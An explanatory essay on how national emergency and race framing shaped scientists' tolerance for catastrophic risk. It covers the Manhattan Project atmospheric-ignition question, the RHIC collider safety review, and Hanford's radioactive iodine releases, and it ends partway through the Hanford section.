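# How national emergency framing changed scientists' tolerance for catastrophic risk, from the Manhattan Project to the AI race

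## What does it mean to say that an emergency changes how much risk scientists accept?

During the Second World War and the Cold War, governments employed scientists on work that could have caused disasters far beyond the laboratory, and defended it on the grounds that an enemy might get there first. Historians and philosophers still argue about how this affected the scientists' own judgement of danger. The question has returned now that companies and governments again speak of a race, this time over artificial intelligence (AI).

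In 1947 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over the factories that had made the explosive for the first atomic bombs and set up a panel to review their safety. The panel concluded that "the degree of risk justified in wartime is no longer appropriate." It accepted that the war had justified the risks, but held that two years of peace had removed that justification. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), a US government body that reported in 1995, quoted the remark in its account of Hanford, the plutonium factory in Washington State whose chimneys had spread radioactive iodine over the surrounding country.

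The claim is that an emergency leads scientists to accept risks they would otherwise refuse, or to hide risks they would otherwise report. These are two separate claims, and testing them requires clearly defined terms.

### Accepting a danger and hiding one

Emergency framing means describing a situation as a threat to national survival that justifies setting ordinary rules aside. A race narrative is the claim that a rival will get a decisive technology first unless one's own side hurries. A government may use emergency framing in an epidemic, where there is no rival, and two firms may race for a market without anyone claiming that the nation is in danger. In weapons work the two usually occur together. A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm on the scale of a city, a nation or all humanity. The scale matters because a country might risk one of its cities to ensure its own survival, but risking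 all humanity would also put the country itself at risk.

Risk tolerance is how much risk a person or institution is willing to bear, while a risk threshold is a stated level of risk above which work must stop or change. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, trace this pair of terms to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped to found formal risk analysis. Tolerance can rise while the threshold stays the same, because people can ignore a written limit, and an institution can have a tolerance without ever writing a limit down. Khlaaf and Myers West think this last situation applies to AI. No public body has settled how much risk AI systems may pose, so in their account the developers have chosen their own levels and loosened them by appealing to an arms race with China. They write as critics and offer more argument than measurement. Their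 history also complicates their case, because Starr had worked on the Hiroshima bomb and proposed strict limits in the middle of a real arms race. But those limits were for nuclear power, where the pressure to beat the Soviet Union was weaker than in weapons work.

Accepting a risk means judging that a danger is worth facing, while concealing a risk means withholding knowledge of the danger from those exposed to it or entitled to decide on it. Concealment is broader than classification, which is the official marking of information as secret, with penalties for disclosure. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments found that officials also kept unclassified information from the public, and that the Atomic Energy Commission kept radiation experiments secret partly to avoid bad publicity and lawsuits.

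A government can keep secrets without concealing a danger. ACHRE distinguished secrecy about the existence of a risk from secrecy about its purpose or the technology behind it. In atomic bomb tests, the government kept the weapon's design and many of the reasons for the test secret, but in many cases still told the public that something hazardous was about to happen. A warning lets a family stay indoors, change what it eats or leave. For each episode, it therefore matters whom the scientists told as well as how much danger they agreed to.

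### How a danger becomes an emergency

Political scientists use the term "securitization" for the process by which an issue comes to be accepted as a security matter, permitting exceptional measures. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, members of what became known as the Copenhagen School, gave the theory its standard form in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). As Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) summarises their scheme, an issue may lie outside politics, or it may be political, in which case people debate it and governments handle it under the usual rules. To move it beyond those rules, someone with authority declares that it threatens the existence of something with a legitimate claim to survive, such as a state, an economy or an ecosystem. This "securitizing move" succeeds only when the relevant audience, which may be the public or a small military or political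 elite, accepts both the threat and the need for emergency measures.

Wæver explained why the word "security" has this power in an earlier chapter, *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995). He treated it as a speech act, meaning that saying the word does something, as making a promise does. A state official who calls a development a security problem thereby claims a right to use "whatever means are necessary to block it." If the state falls, all its other questions become irrelevant, so the threat to its survival must come first. By that reasoning, the threat also comes before a limit on how much iodine may leave a chimney.

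Scientists fit awkwardly into this scheme because they may be either the audience or the people making the declaration. Several of the physicists who went on to build the atomic bomb warned President Roosevelt about the German danger on their own initiative. The theory also sets aside whether a threat is real. Wæver studied what elites do by declaring a threat, and he wrote that something is by definition a security problem when they declare it so. Calling an issue securitized therefore doesn't imply that anyone exaggerated it. Critics have complained that the school takes real threats too lightly, and some want governments to treat climate change as an emergency because they think it is one.

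### When setting the rules aside might be right

In *Just and Unjust Wars*, the American philosopher Michael Walzer (1977) asked when an emergency really justifies breaking a rule, a question the Copenhagen School would later put aside. He borrowed the phrase "supreme emergency" from Winston Churchill, who had used it to describe Britain's position in 1939. Walzer thought Churchill was partly heightening his rhetoric, but he also found an argument in the phrase and gave it two conditions. The danger must be imminent, and it must be of an unusual and horrifying kind. A Nazi victory would have met the second condition, but most defeats do not, because a nation can survive a lost province, a heavy indemnity or a humiliated government.

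Walzer's example was the British bombing of German cities. Between the summer of 1940 and the summer of 1942 Hitler's armies were winning everywhere, and Britain's only offensive weapon was a bomber force that could reliably hit nothing smaller than a fairly large city. Walzer described the choice as a wager of a "determinate crime", the killing of innocent people, against an "immeasurable evil". He allowed the wager only if the person making it had studied the case closely, taken the best advice and looked for alternatives, and if the fear behind it was neither hysterical nor self-serving. He refused to attach numbers, but said that the more certain a German victory looked without the bombing, the easier the bombing was to justify.

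Walzer held that the emergency justified bombing German cities only for a limited time. In July 1942 Churchill acknowledged that Soviet resistance and American entry into the war had opened other ways to win. Yet the raids grew heavier until the spring of 1945. About 300,000 Germans died in the bombing, and Walzer concluded that most of the civilians among them died after the emergency had passed. For the atomic scientists, he thought the justification ended in November 1944, when they learned how little progress German physicists had made.

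Applying this idea to scientific risk raises two difficulties. First, the leaders Walzer discusses inflicted certain deaths on foreigners for an uncertain gain, whereas scientists who run a dangerous experiment usually impose a small chance of a very large loss, perhaps on their own side too. Second, Jeremy Waldron, in *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, asks whether one's enemies can invoke the idea as well. If they can, two states can each set the rules aside out of fear of the other.

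### The break-even probability

Walzer declined to calculate, but a chance of disaster invites calculation, and writing it out makes clear which beliefs do the work. Suppose the rival has a chance *w* of winning if one's own side holds back, and that the rival's victory would cost *R*. Holding back then carries an expected harm of *w* × *R*. Going ahead cuts the rival's chance by some amount *q*, but brings a chance *p* of a disaster that costs *C*. Its expected harm is

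(*w* − *q*) × *R* + *p* × *C*.

Going ahead looks justified when this is smaller than *w* × *R*. The term *w* × *R* appears on both sides and drops out, which leaves

*p* × *C* < *q* × *R*.

The break-even probability, the chance of disaster at which the two expected harms are equal, is therefore

*p*\* = *q* × *R* / *C*.

In an invented case, a disaster would kill 100 million people and the rival's victory would do as much harm as one million deaths, so *R*/*C* is 0.01. Going ahead lowers the rival's chance of winning by ten percentage points, so *q* is 0.1. The expected harm avoided is equal to 100,000 deaths. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 100 million people has the same expected harm, so *p*\* is 0.001. Anybody who accepts these figures should go ahead if the chance of disaster is one in ten thousand and refuse if it is one in a hundred.

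Emergency framing changes *R* by making the rival's victory look worse, and a race narrative changes *q* by making one's own haste look more decisive. Both raise the level of risk that looks acceptable, though neither affects the physical hazard.

| What the decision-maker believes | *q* | *R*/*C* | *p*\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| The rival's victory would be ten times worse | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
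| One's own effort matters five times as much | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| The rival is not racing | 0 | any | 0 |

From the first row to the fourth, the tolerable chance of disaster rises from one in a thousand to one in twenty, though the experiment is no safer. If *R* has no limit, as Walzer's word "immeasurable" might suggest, the formula no longer limits how much risk is acceptable. With *q* at 0.1, once the rival's victory counts as more than ten times as bad as the disaster, *p*\* exceeds 1 and even a certain disaster looks acceptable.

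The last row matters most for the history. No effort can reduce the rival's chance below zero, so *q* can't exceed *w*. If the rival is not racing, *w* is zero, so *q* and *p*\* are zero too, and fear of that rival justifies no chance of disaster, however small. The same holds when one's own work would make no difference to the outcome. *q* can also be negative, when a project provokes the rival into racing and so raises the chance it was meant to lower. Students of international politics use the term "security dilemma" for cases where one state arms for defence and its neighbours, unable to tell defence from attack, arm in turn, which leaves everyone less secure.

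With no rival, the break-even point is zero only if the race was the sole reason for the work. Nuclear research also promised electricity and medicine. If such benefits are worth *B*, the break-even point becomes (*q* × *R* + *B*) / *C*, which is *B*/*C* when there is no rival.

Even with good numbers, the formula has no term for who bears the risk. It adds everyone's losses into *C*, so a danger concentrated on the farms around one factory counts the same as one spread thinly over a nation if the total losses are equal. Khlaaf and Myers West cite Starr's example of this problem, which compares one person disabled for a year with 365 people disabled for a day each. The total is the same in both cases, but a society that cares about individuals will count the first as worse.

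The formula also does not determine who decides. The values of *R* and *C* are judgements about what a nation can bear to lose, and a physicist has no special authority over them. Starr held that in a democracy the technologist's role ends once he has measured the risk. Concealment is especially harmful here because people who do not know about a danger cannot dispute anyone's estimate of the danger or of the enemy.

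Often, too, nobody knows *p*. If honest estimates range from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred and the break-even point is one in a thousand, the calculation can't determine whether the risk is worth taking, and anyone who wants to proceed can pick the lower figure. Sometimes people don't even know what to estimate. In 1949 nobody at Hanford understood that radioactive iodine reached people, especially children, mainly through milk from cows that grazed on contaminated pasture.

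Walzer would object even if the numbers were known. To mock such calculations, he made up an example in which exactly 278,966 civilians are killed to save some unknown larger number, and called such an act "fantastic, godlike, frightening, and horrendous". He would let calculation override people's rights only when defeat threatened disaster for a whole political community, never merely to win sooner or more decisively. The formula sets no such minimum for *R*, so passing it is at most the beginning of a justification.

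### What would count as evidence

Historians cannot directly measure how much risk past scientists would tolerate. Written limits on risk are the best substitute because they are dated and often numerical, so historians can compare them from year to year. Decisions show whether people followed those limits. Letters, minutes and later interviews give people's reasons, though people remember their own reasons favorably.

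A single night at Hanford shows why we need to look at usual practice, particular decisions and the reasons for them. By 1949 the plant commonly let its uranium fuel cool for 90 to 100 days before dissolving it, so that most of the radioactive iodine decayed first. That December its operators dissolved fuel after only 16 days so that the Air Force could practise detecting Soviet plutonium factories. The usual practice suggests caution, but this decision suggests a willingness to accept more risk. Accounts of the reasons differ. Some people have suggested that the Air Force pressed for the release in spite of bad weather. Jack Healy, the Hanford health scientist who gave the go-ahead, gave a different account from ACHRE's and recalled no such pressure.

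Even a clear change in limits may come from better knowledge rather than from the emergency. Scientists worked out the milk route soon after 1949, and a plant that tightened its rules after learning of it would have done so in war or peace. If knowledge is the cause, limits should change after discoveries, regardless of relations with the enemy.

New equipment can have the same effect. In 1948, Hanford began using scrubbers and filters to remove iodine from its exhaust. Once a safeguard exists and is cheap, people demand a level of safety they could not have had before, though their attitude to danger may not have changed.

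The hardest alternative to rule out is that the benefit really was larger. If an enemy is close to a decisive weapon, *q* and *R* really are high, and a scientist who accepts more risk has made no error. Emergency framing and a true emergency produce the same behaviour for as long as the emergency lasts. Once the danger recedes and people know it has, a scientist who was weighing real benefits should become more cautious, while one who was moved by the framing may carry on as before.

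## Did the Manhattan Project's physicists accept a chance of igniting the atmosphere?

The Manhattan Project's physicists took the danger of igniting the atmosphere seriously in 1942, checked it while they went on working, and had mostly dismissed it by the time of the test. The surviving evidence supports much less than the popular story, in which they calculated that the chance was small and tested the bomb anyway. If that story were true, it would be a very clear case of scientists accepting a catastrophic risk to all humanity because of an emergency. The famous number for the chance of ignition comes from a 1959 magazine article.

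### Teller's question

In July 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, gathered a small group of theorists at Berkeley. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski among those present. Besides the atomic bomb, they discussed a larger weapon, later called the "Super" or hydrogen bomb, in which an atomic explosion would heat a vessel of deuterium (heavy hydrogen) until its nuclei fused. Teller asked whether the same heat might fuse the nitrogen in the air.

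John Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* includes the transcript of an interview in which Bethe described what followed. Oppenheimer called it "a terrible possibility" and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory. Meanwhile, Bethe calculated whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react and found it "just incredibly unlikely". Teller soon agreed, and so did Oppenheimer when he came back.

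Compton was on holiday at a lake in Michigan. According to Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, he and Oppenheimer talked there in the summer of 1942 and concluded that only further experiments could settle the question. The science writer Philip Ball, in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, puts the meeting in July 1943, but Bethe remembered 1942, when the Berkeley group was meeting. In Ball's account, they decided they had to press ahead and try to measure the danger as they went, because German scientists might be working on their own bomb.

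Continuing the research in 1942 did not yet put the atmosphere at risk. Any danger would come only with the first bomb test, three years later, so work could go on while the theorists checked whether ignition was possible.

Compton stayed worried longer than the others. Bethe told Horgan that Compton never saw his calculations or the better ones Konopinski later made at Los Alamos. Teller said in an interview for Web of Stories, an online archive of recorded memoirs, that Compton took the problem seriously enough to use it as one of the main arguments for setting up a separate laboratory.

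### Why the air does not burn

When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, they can form a magnesium nucleus and a fast helium nucleus (an alpha particle), releasing 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy, compared with a few electronvolts from burning a molecule of fuel. Nitrogen nuclei almost never fuse in ordinary air because their positive charges repel each other. To fuse, they have to collide at very high speed, which requires extremely hot air. Teller feared that a bomb would heat one patch of air enough to start fusion, that this fusion would heat the next patch, and that the burning would spread around the globe.

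Fusion can spread through the air only if each new patch gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. At the temperatures this requires, air is a mixture of bare nuclei and loose electrons. The nuclei pass some of their energy to the electrons, which are thousands of times lighter and swerve sharply near a nucleus, giving off X-rays. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so their energy escapes without heating the surrounding air.

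Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin compared the rates of energy gain and loss in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a secret Los Alamos report (LA-602) dated August 1946. They had no measurements of how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they deliberately overestimated the danger wherever they were unsure. They assumed that any two nuclei that came within touching distance at sufficient speed would react, and that every reaction would release the full 17.7 MeV. Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature.

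They called the ratio of energy losses to energy gains the "safety factor". It was in the thousands at lower temperatures but shrank as the air grew hotter, reaching about 1.6 just above 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees. At that point fusion would replace well over half the energy the air was losing, which they called the only disquieting feature of their results. Wiescher and Langanke say that a bomb heats the air to a few million degrees, less than one ten-thousandth of that temperature.

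The size of the hot region also matters. An alpha particle from the reaction travels about 57 metres through air before losing its energy, so in a smaller fireball much of the energy would escape before it could sustain the reaction. To heat a ball of air 57 metres in radius to 10 MeV, a bomb would have to completely fission more than a million kilograms of uranium or plutonium and put all the energy into the air. The first bomb fissioned about one kilogram, and the authors estimated that at most one per cent of a fission bomb's energy would be available for such heating.

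A hydrogen bomb might heat the air more efficiently, and "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" considered bombs of more than 1,000 cubic metres. But in a larger hot region, the escaping radiation takes still more energy from fast electrons by colliding with them, a process called Compton scattering. The paper concluded that this extra loss would make a chain reaction in air impossible.

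### What they had on paper before the test

LA-602 was written a year after the first test, Trinity, in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, though it is often cited as the calculation that cleared the test. The historian Alex Wellerstein notes on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog that Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943, which he has found cited as LA-001 but has never seen. He thinks the wartime reasoning was probably similar, though he can't confirm it. Bethe remembered "one or two very good papers" and said the matter was absolutely clear before the test.

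The last page of the 1946 report is less confident than its summary. It says that "some other less simple mode of burning" might keep going in the atmosphere, and that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through its shock and radioactivity. It calls further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. The measurements it asked for had not been made before the Trinity test.

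People at the test site joked about the danger. Enrico Fermi, one of the project's leading physicists, offered to take bets on whether the bomb would set fire to the atmosphere. Bethe said that Fermi didn't believe it would and wanted to relieve the tension, and that he himself worried only that the bomb would fizzle. But James Conant, the chemist who helped oversee the project from Washington, wrote that the flash lasted so long that for a moment he thought the atmosphere had caught fire, a possibility people had "jokingly referred to a few minutes earlier".

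Three months later Teller sent Fermi answers to the likely objections to a hydrogen bomb. He wrote that there was "not the remotest possibility" of its igniting the atmosphere, and that in his opinion the risks had been greater at Trinity, because the conclusions had then rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts". Wellerstein suspects that Teller was playing up the earlier uncertainty to make the new conclusion look more certain by comparison, which is plausible, since Teller badly wanted to build the weapon. Still, Teller was the man who had raised the question, and his account doesn't quite fit Bethe's memory that everything was clear. The theorists seem to have thought ignition impossible, or so nearly impossible that they didn't need to decide whether to accept the risk, and to have trusted a calculation that used pessimistic assumptions where data were missing.

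### Where "three in a million" comes from

The three-in-a-million figure first appeared on 8 March 1959 in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, in an article by the novelist Pearl Buck about a conversation with Compton. Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had proved to be more than "approximately three in one million", and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage.

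No known wartime document contains the figure, and LA-602 gives no probability. The physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced one. When he asked Bethe about it in 2000, Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton must have made up the number "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Ball is suspicious of the article itself, because many of Buck's quotations match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. Kent leans toward trusting the article, because Compton lived for three more years and, as far as Kent knows, never corrected it, even though it made him look willing to risk human extinction.

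Teller's interview is weak evidence that such numbers were circulating in 1945. He said that measurements and better calculations after the war had moved the physicists' assurance from "one in a million" to "one in many trillions", but he was an old man speaking loosely and may have absorbed the legend.

Later writers have changed the number. Horgan gives it as "one in three million", which is nine times smaller, and repeats this in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*. A more common mistake is to treat the number as the physicists' estimate of the risk, when in Buck's article it was Compton's risk threshold.

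In the same article, Buck reports Compton saying that enslavement by the Nazis would be preferable to any risk of ending the human race, which counts against the popular story. Taken literally, this means that no chance of extinction was worth taking to beat Hitler, which contradicts a threshold of three in a million. Perhaps Compton regarded three in a million as nearly nothing. Either way, he put human extinction in a different class from defeat, even by Nazi Germany. If Buck reported him fairly, the emergency made Compton willing to consider a tiny risk of extinction, but no more.

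Even a tiny risk of killing everyone is not negligible. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting the people who would never have been born.

### Who was told

Daniel Ellsberg, the former nuclear war planner who leaked the Pentagon Papers, discussed the episode in his book *The Doomsday Machine*. According to a reader's comment on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, he argued that nothing in the historical record shows the scientists ever raised the risk with US civilian authorities, so they presumably decided among themselves that it was acceptable. The comment contrasts them with the German scientists, who supposedly told Hitler about the risk, which led him to refuse the bomb.

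The first part holds up, as far as an argument from silence can. Oppenheimer told Compton, a fellow physicist. Conant, a civilian official with real authority, knew of the worry by the day of the test at the latest. Teller's letter of October 1945 ended up in files kept by aides to the secretary of war, but it dealt with a future weapon and came after Trinity. None of this shows whether President Roosevelt, President Truman or the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, heard about ignition before the test, since much of the project's business went on in conversation.

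If the scientists never told the president about the risk, whether that was concealment depends on what they believed at the time. By 1945 the theorists thought they had ruled it out, and few people report a discarded worry to a president. Silence in the summer of 1942 is harder to excuse, because for a short time Oppenheimer and Compton thought the bomb might destroy the world, and they decided what to do about it while meeting beside a lake. If the calculations had left a small but real chance of catastrophe, the decision to accept it would not have been theirs to make.

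The German half of the comparison rests on the 1970 memoirs of Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, which don't support it. Speer recalled asking the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether scientists could control a fission chain reaction with certainty, and getting no final answer. He wrote that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the thought of ruling over a glowing star, though Hitler sometimes joked about it. This was a layman's fear of runaway fission and had nothing to do with nitrogen. Speer does not describe Heisenberg warning Hitler, and in Ball's account the Germans held back because they doubted they could finish a bomb in time to affect the war.

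### The question comes back in peacetime

In early 1946 the Americans were preparing to explode atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, one of them under water. The war was over, and no other country had such a weapon. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate who worked on matter at high pressure, wrote to Bethe that the underwater explosion might start a fusion reaction in the sea. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he objected to the standard of proof. He wrote that, to an outsider, the argument for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" looked "exceedingly weak".

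According to Wellerstein, Bridgman mainly feared that the public would later learn how thin the safety argument had been and turn against science. He did not really expect the world to end. Norris Bradbury, then director of Los Alamos, forwarded the letter to Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the bomb project, and Bethe published a short article that March on whether air or water could explode. Wellerstein wonders whether the letter also prompted LA-602. That report is dated 14 August 1946, almost three weeks after the underwater explosion on 25 July. Even with no enemy to beat, the laboratory went ahead before its fullest written argument was ready.

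In the 1950s, the Oak Ridge laboratory built an accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen and other nuclei fuse. For security reasons, nobody directly told Alexander Zucker, one of the young physicists who took the measurements, why the government wanted them. Wiescher and Langanke report that fusion turned out to be less likely than Teller and his colleagues had assumed. By then the United States had begun testing hydrogen bombs hundreds of times more powerful than the Trinity device. Wiescher and Langanke say the fear of ignition persisted throughout the test programme, but Wellerstein finds little evidence that it troubled anyone much.

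The public heard about it again in 1975, when Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, published "The Ultimate Catastrophe" in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He cited Buck's figure of three in a million and asked for someone to redo the calculation on a modern computer. Bethe replied, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." The director of the Livermore weapons laboratory told the Department of Energy much the same in a classified letter.

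Two Livermore physicists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, published the most complete answer in 1979. They calculated the conditions under which a planet's air or oceans could burn, and found that nitrogen could not sustain the reaction. The oceans could burn only if they held about twenty times as much deuterium as they do and somebody set off a 20-million-megaton bomb in them, about 400,000 times the yield of the largest bomb ever exploded. The true chance of igniting the atmosphere at Trinity was zero, as Bethe had always maintained.

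### The same kind of risk without a war

A peacetime case shows how much the war shaped physicists' behaviour in 1945, when they thought a catastrophe was impossible but couldn't prove it by experiment. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. In a reply to a reader's letter in *Scientific American*, the physicist Frank Wilczek mentioned strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter containing particles called strange quarks. If a strangelet were stable and negatively charged, it might attract ordinary nuclei and convert them, and eventually the whole earth, into more of itself. Wilczek called a disaster implausible, but the press reported the idea, and Brookhaven's director asked four physicists for a report. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) notes that Wilczek was one of the four.

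In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues gave two reasons to think a disaster was unlikely. Theory suggested that each of the necessary steps was improbable, and cosmic rays (fast particles from space) had been causing similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without turning it into strange matter. They used the Moon's survival to calculate upper limits on the risk, which varied with their assumptions.

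The weakest of these limits in the first version of the report was a chance of about one in 10,000 that the collider would destroy the earth during its ten-year life. The four authors said this left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent objected that no sane person would reassure the public that way. With six billion people alive, that limit allowed an expected 600,000 deaths. A different group's limit of one in 50 million still allowed 120, and Kent doubted that any government would authorise an experiment certain to kill 120 people. He compared the collider with British limits on radioactive waste and argued that the acceptable chance should be far below one in a thousand trillion a year.

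The revised report dropped the remark about comfort, tightened the limits about tenfold, and explicitly left open what risk was acceptable. But as far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never sought new authorisation based on it.

The upper limit on risk that Jaffe and colleagues first called comfortable was about thirty times the figure at which Compton supposedly would have stopped the atomic bomb. The comparison is inexact, because an upper limit is not an estimate and they always said that the theoretical arguments alone ruled out disaster, much as Bethe did about nitrogen. But they had no enemy to beat, and like the bomb physicists they trusted the theory and treated the remaining doubt as a formality. That suggests this attitude was more a habit of the profession than an effect of the war. The war did change who could object. Kent read the Brookhaven report and got it corrected, while almost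 nobody outside Los Alamos could read LA-602 until the government declassified it in the 1970s.

Bridgman's complaint about the standard of proof received its formal statement much later, from three researchers at Oxford. When experts calculate that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out, they have given the chance of disaster if their argument is sound. The full probability has two parts:

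*P*(disaster) = *P*(disaster if sound) × *P*(sound) + *P*(disaster if flawed) × *P*(flawed).

If the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and the chance of disaster given such a flaw is also one in a thousand, then the possibility of a flaw adds a one-in-a-million risk of disaster. That is a thousand times the experts' own figure. This added risk would remain even if the experts had calculated a probability of zero, because their calculation assumes the argument is sound.

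They think serious flaws are at least that common. One statistical study of medical journals implied that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers would deserve retraction if every journal faced the scrutiny that the top ones do. Brookhaven's own safety case overlooked that the earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because nobody would be alive to notice if the earth had been destroyed. The collider ran for five years before two other researchers pointed this out and repaired the argument. Los Alamos also made a mistake in 1954, when its designers expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly treated one form of lithium in the bomb as inert. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

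Ord and colleagues applied the formula to the fear that collisions in CERN's Large Hadron Collider might create black holes. If society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, then the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They knew of no argument for so low a number and asked for more work by people other than physicists. But they praised the CERN physicists for giving several arguments, so that if the first failed the second still applied. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) similarly concludes that most of the upper bound on the collider's risk comes from the chance that its safety assessment is wrong.

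Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning would not forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. Dropping a pencil has no plausible way of destroying the world, so they consider it no more suspect than holding it. Nitrogen fusion was a plausible way of destroying the world, at least in July 1942.

If each of the two unknowns has a probability of one in a thousand, the formula gives one in a million for Trinity, close to the figure that Buck attributed to Compton. No record suggests that anyone reasoned this way at the time, and the second one-in-a-thousand figure is probably too high for nitrogen. At Castle Bravo the designers were wrong by a factor of between two and four. The Trinity bomb's energy was about a hundred million times too small for ignition, so an error of that size would have made no difference. Only a kind of burning that nobody had thought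 of could have ignited the atmosphere, and Konopinski, Marvin and Teller still left that possibility open a year after the test.

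## Did safety limits loosen in wartime and tighten again in peace?

Nitrogen in the atmosphere could never have ignited, so the fear that it would left no record of harm for historians to compare from year to year. They can make that comparison for the plutonium works at Hanford, which released radioactive iodine in the last months of the war, in the first years of peace and again during the alarm over the first Soviet bomb, and whose staff kept daily logs. The danger fell on the counties downwind and was well short of a catastrophic risk to a city or a nation. The record only partly supports the claim that safety limits loosened in wartime, because Hanford released most of its iodine after Japan had surrendered.

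### What waiting would have cost

Hanford's reactors bombarded uranium with neutrons, which turned some of it into plutonium and made iodine-131, a radioactive form of iodine that collects in the thyroid. Workers then dissolved the fuel in acid to extract the plutonium. At that stage about nine-tenths of the iodine went up a 200-foot chimney, according to *Iodine-131 Releases From the Hanford Site, 1944 Through 1947* (Heeb, 1993), an official reconstruction based on the plant's logs.

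The simplest protection was to wait. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so about 5 per cent remains after 35 days and about 0.04 per cent after 90. Waiting longer would have delayed the flow of plutonium once, by the extra weeks, and the plant could then have continued at the same rate if it had room to store the fuel. But in 1945 a delay of several weeks was what the project least wanted.

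In 1943, researchers at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory warned that radioactive iodine would harm the thyroid. Hanford's scientists knew about the danger and recommended cooling fuel for 54 to 62 days. According to the historical note in Oregon State University Libraries' *Roy Haber Hanford Nuclear Reservation Downwinders Case Collection, 1942-1997*, the average cooling time was often much shorter, especially in wartime.

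Hanford cooled its wartime fuel for less time than recommended, but accounts differ on how much less. The National Academies' *Summary and Conclusions* on the Hanford releases gives "only a few days of cooling", while Heeb gives 30 days or longer. Carl Gamertsfelder, assistant to Hanford's head of radiation protection, told Department of Energy interviewers that the first fuel had cooled for about 35 days. Heeb's figure is based on plant records and Gamertsfelder's memory roughly agrees with it, so about a month is more likely. Fuel dissolved after 35 days still gave off five to ten times as much iodine as fuel cooled for the recommended time. The recommendation stayed the same during the war, and the managers accepted the risk of ignoring it.

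### The peak came after the surrender

Heeb calculated the releases month by month. The figures below are in curies, a unit of radioactivity. For comparison, the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island released about 15 curies of iodine.

| Period | Iodine released (curies) | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| December 1944 to March 1945 | 7,600 | 1,900 |
| April to August 1945 | 269,000 | 54,000 |
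| September to December 1945 | 281,000 | 70,000 |
| 1946 | 96,000 | 8,000 |
| 1947 | 32,000 | 2,700 |

The total is about 685,000 curies, and about 60 per cent of it escaped after August 1945. The worst month was October 1945, with 92,000 curies.

Part of the reason is that Hanford reached full output just as the war was ending, with its third reactor started in February 1945 and its second extraction plant at work by April. Fuel dissolved in early September had left the reactors while Japan was still fighting. But that can't explain October through December, when managers could have let the fuel sit for another month before dissolving it, and no enemy would have benefited. The wartime pace continued, much as the bombing of German cities did in Walzer's account after the emergency had passed.

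Releases then fell quickly, from 62,000 curies in December 1945 to under 12,000 in January 1946, and were below 300 a month by November 1947. Output fell when one of the three reactors shut down in 1946, but longer cooling did more to reduce releases. Gamertsfelder remembered that Herbert Parker, the head of radiation protection, began lobbying for longer cooling as soon as his group measured how much iodine was going up the chimney. The cooling time rose to 45 days, then 50, and eventually to 80 or 90. Parker had also refused to work for anybody responsible for producing plutonium, so the company put his group in its Medical Division. Gamertsfelder did not know who had argued against Parker, because those disputes took place above his level.

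The 1947 review found the wartime degree of risk no longer appropriate, endorsing a change that had been under way for a year or more. The AEC went further in 1948 by setting up a working group on chimney gases. According to ACHRE, its chairman wrote that, given the uncertainties, "no limit short of zero should be considered satisfactory for the present." That year Hanford began fitting scrubbers, which removed about 90 per cent of the iodine. By 1949 daily releases were a thousandth of their wartime highs.

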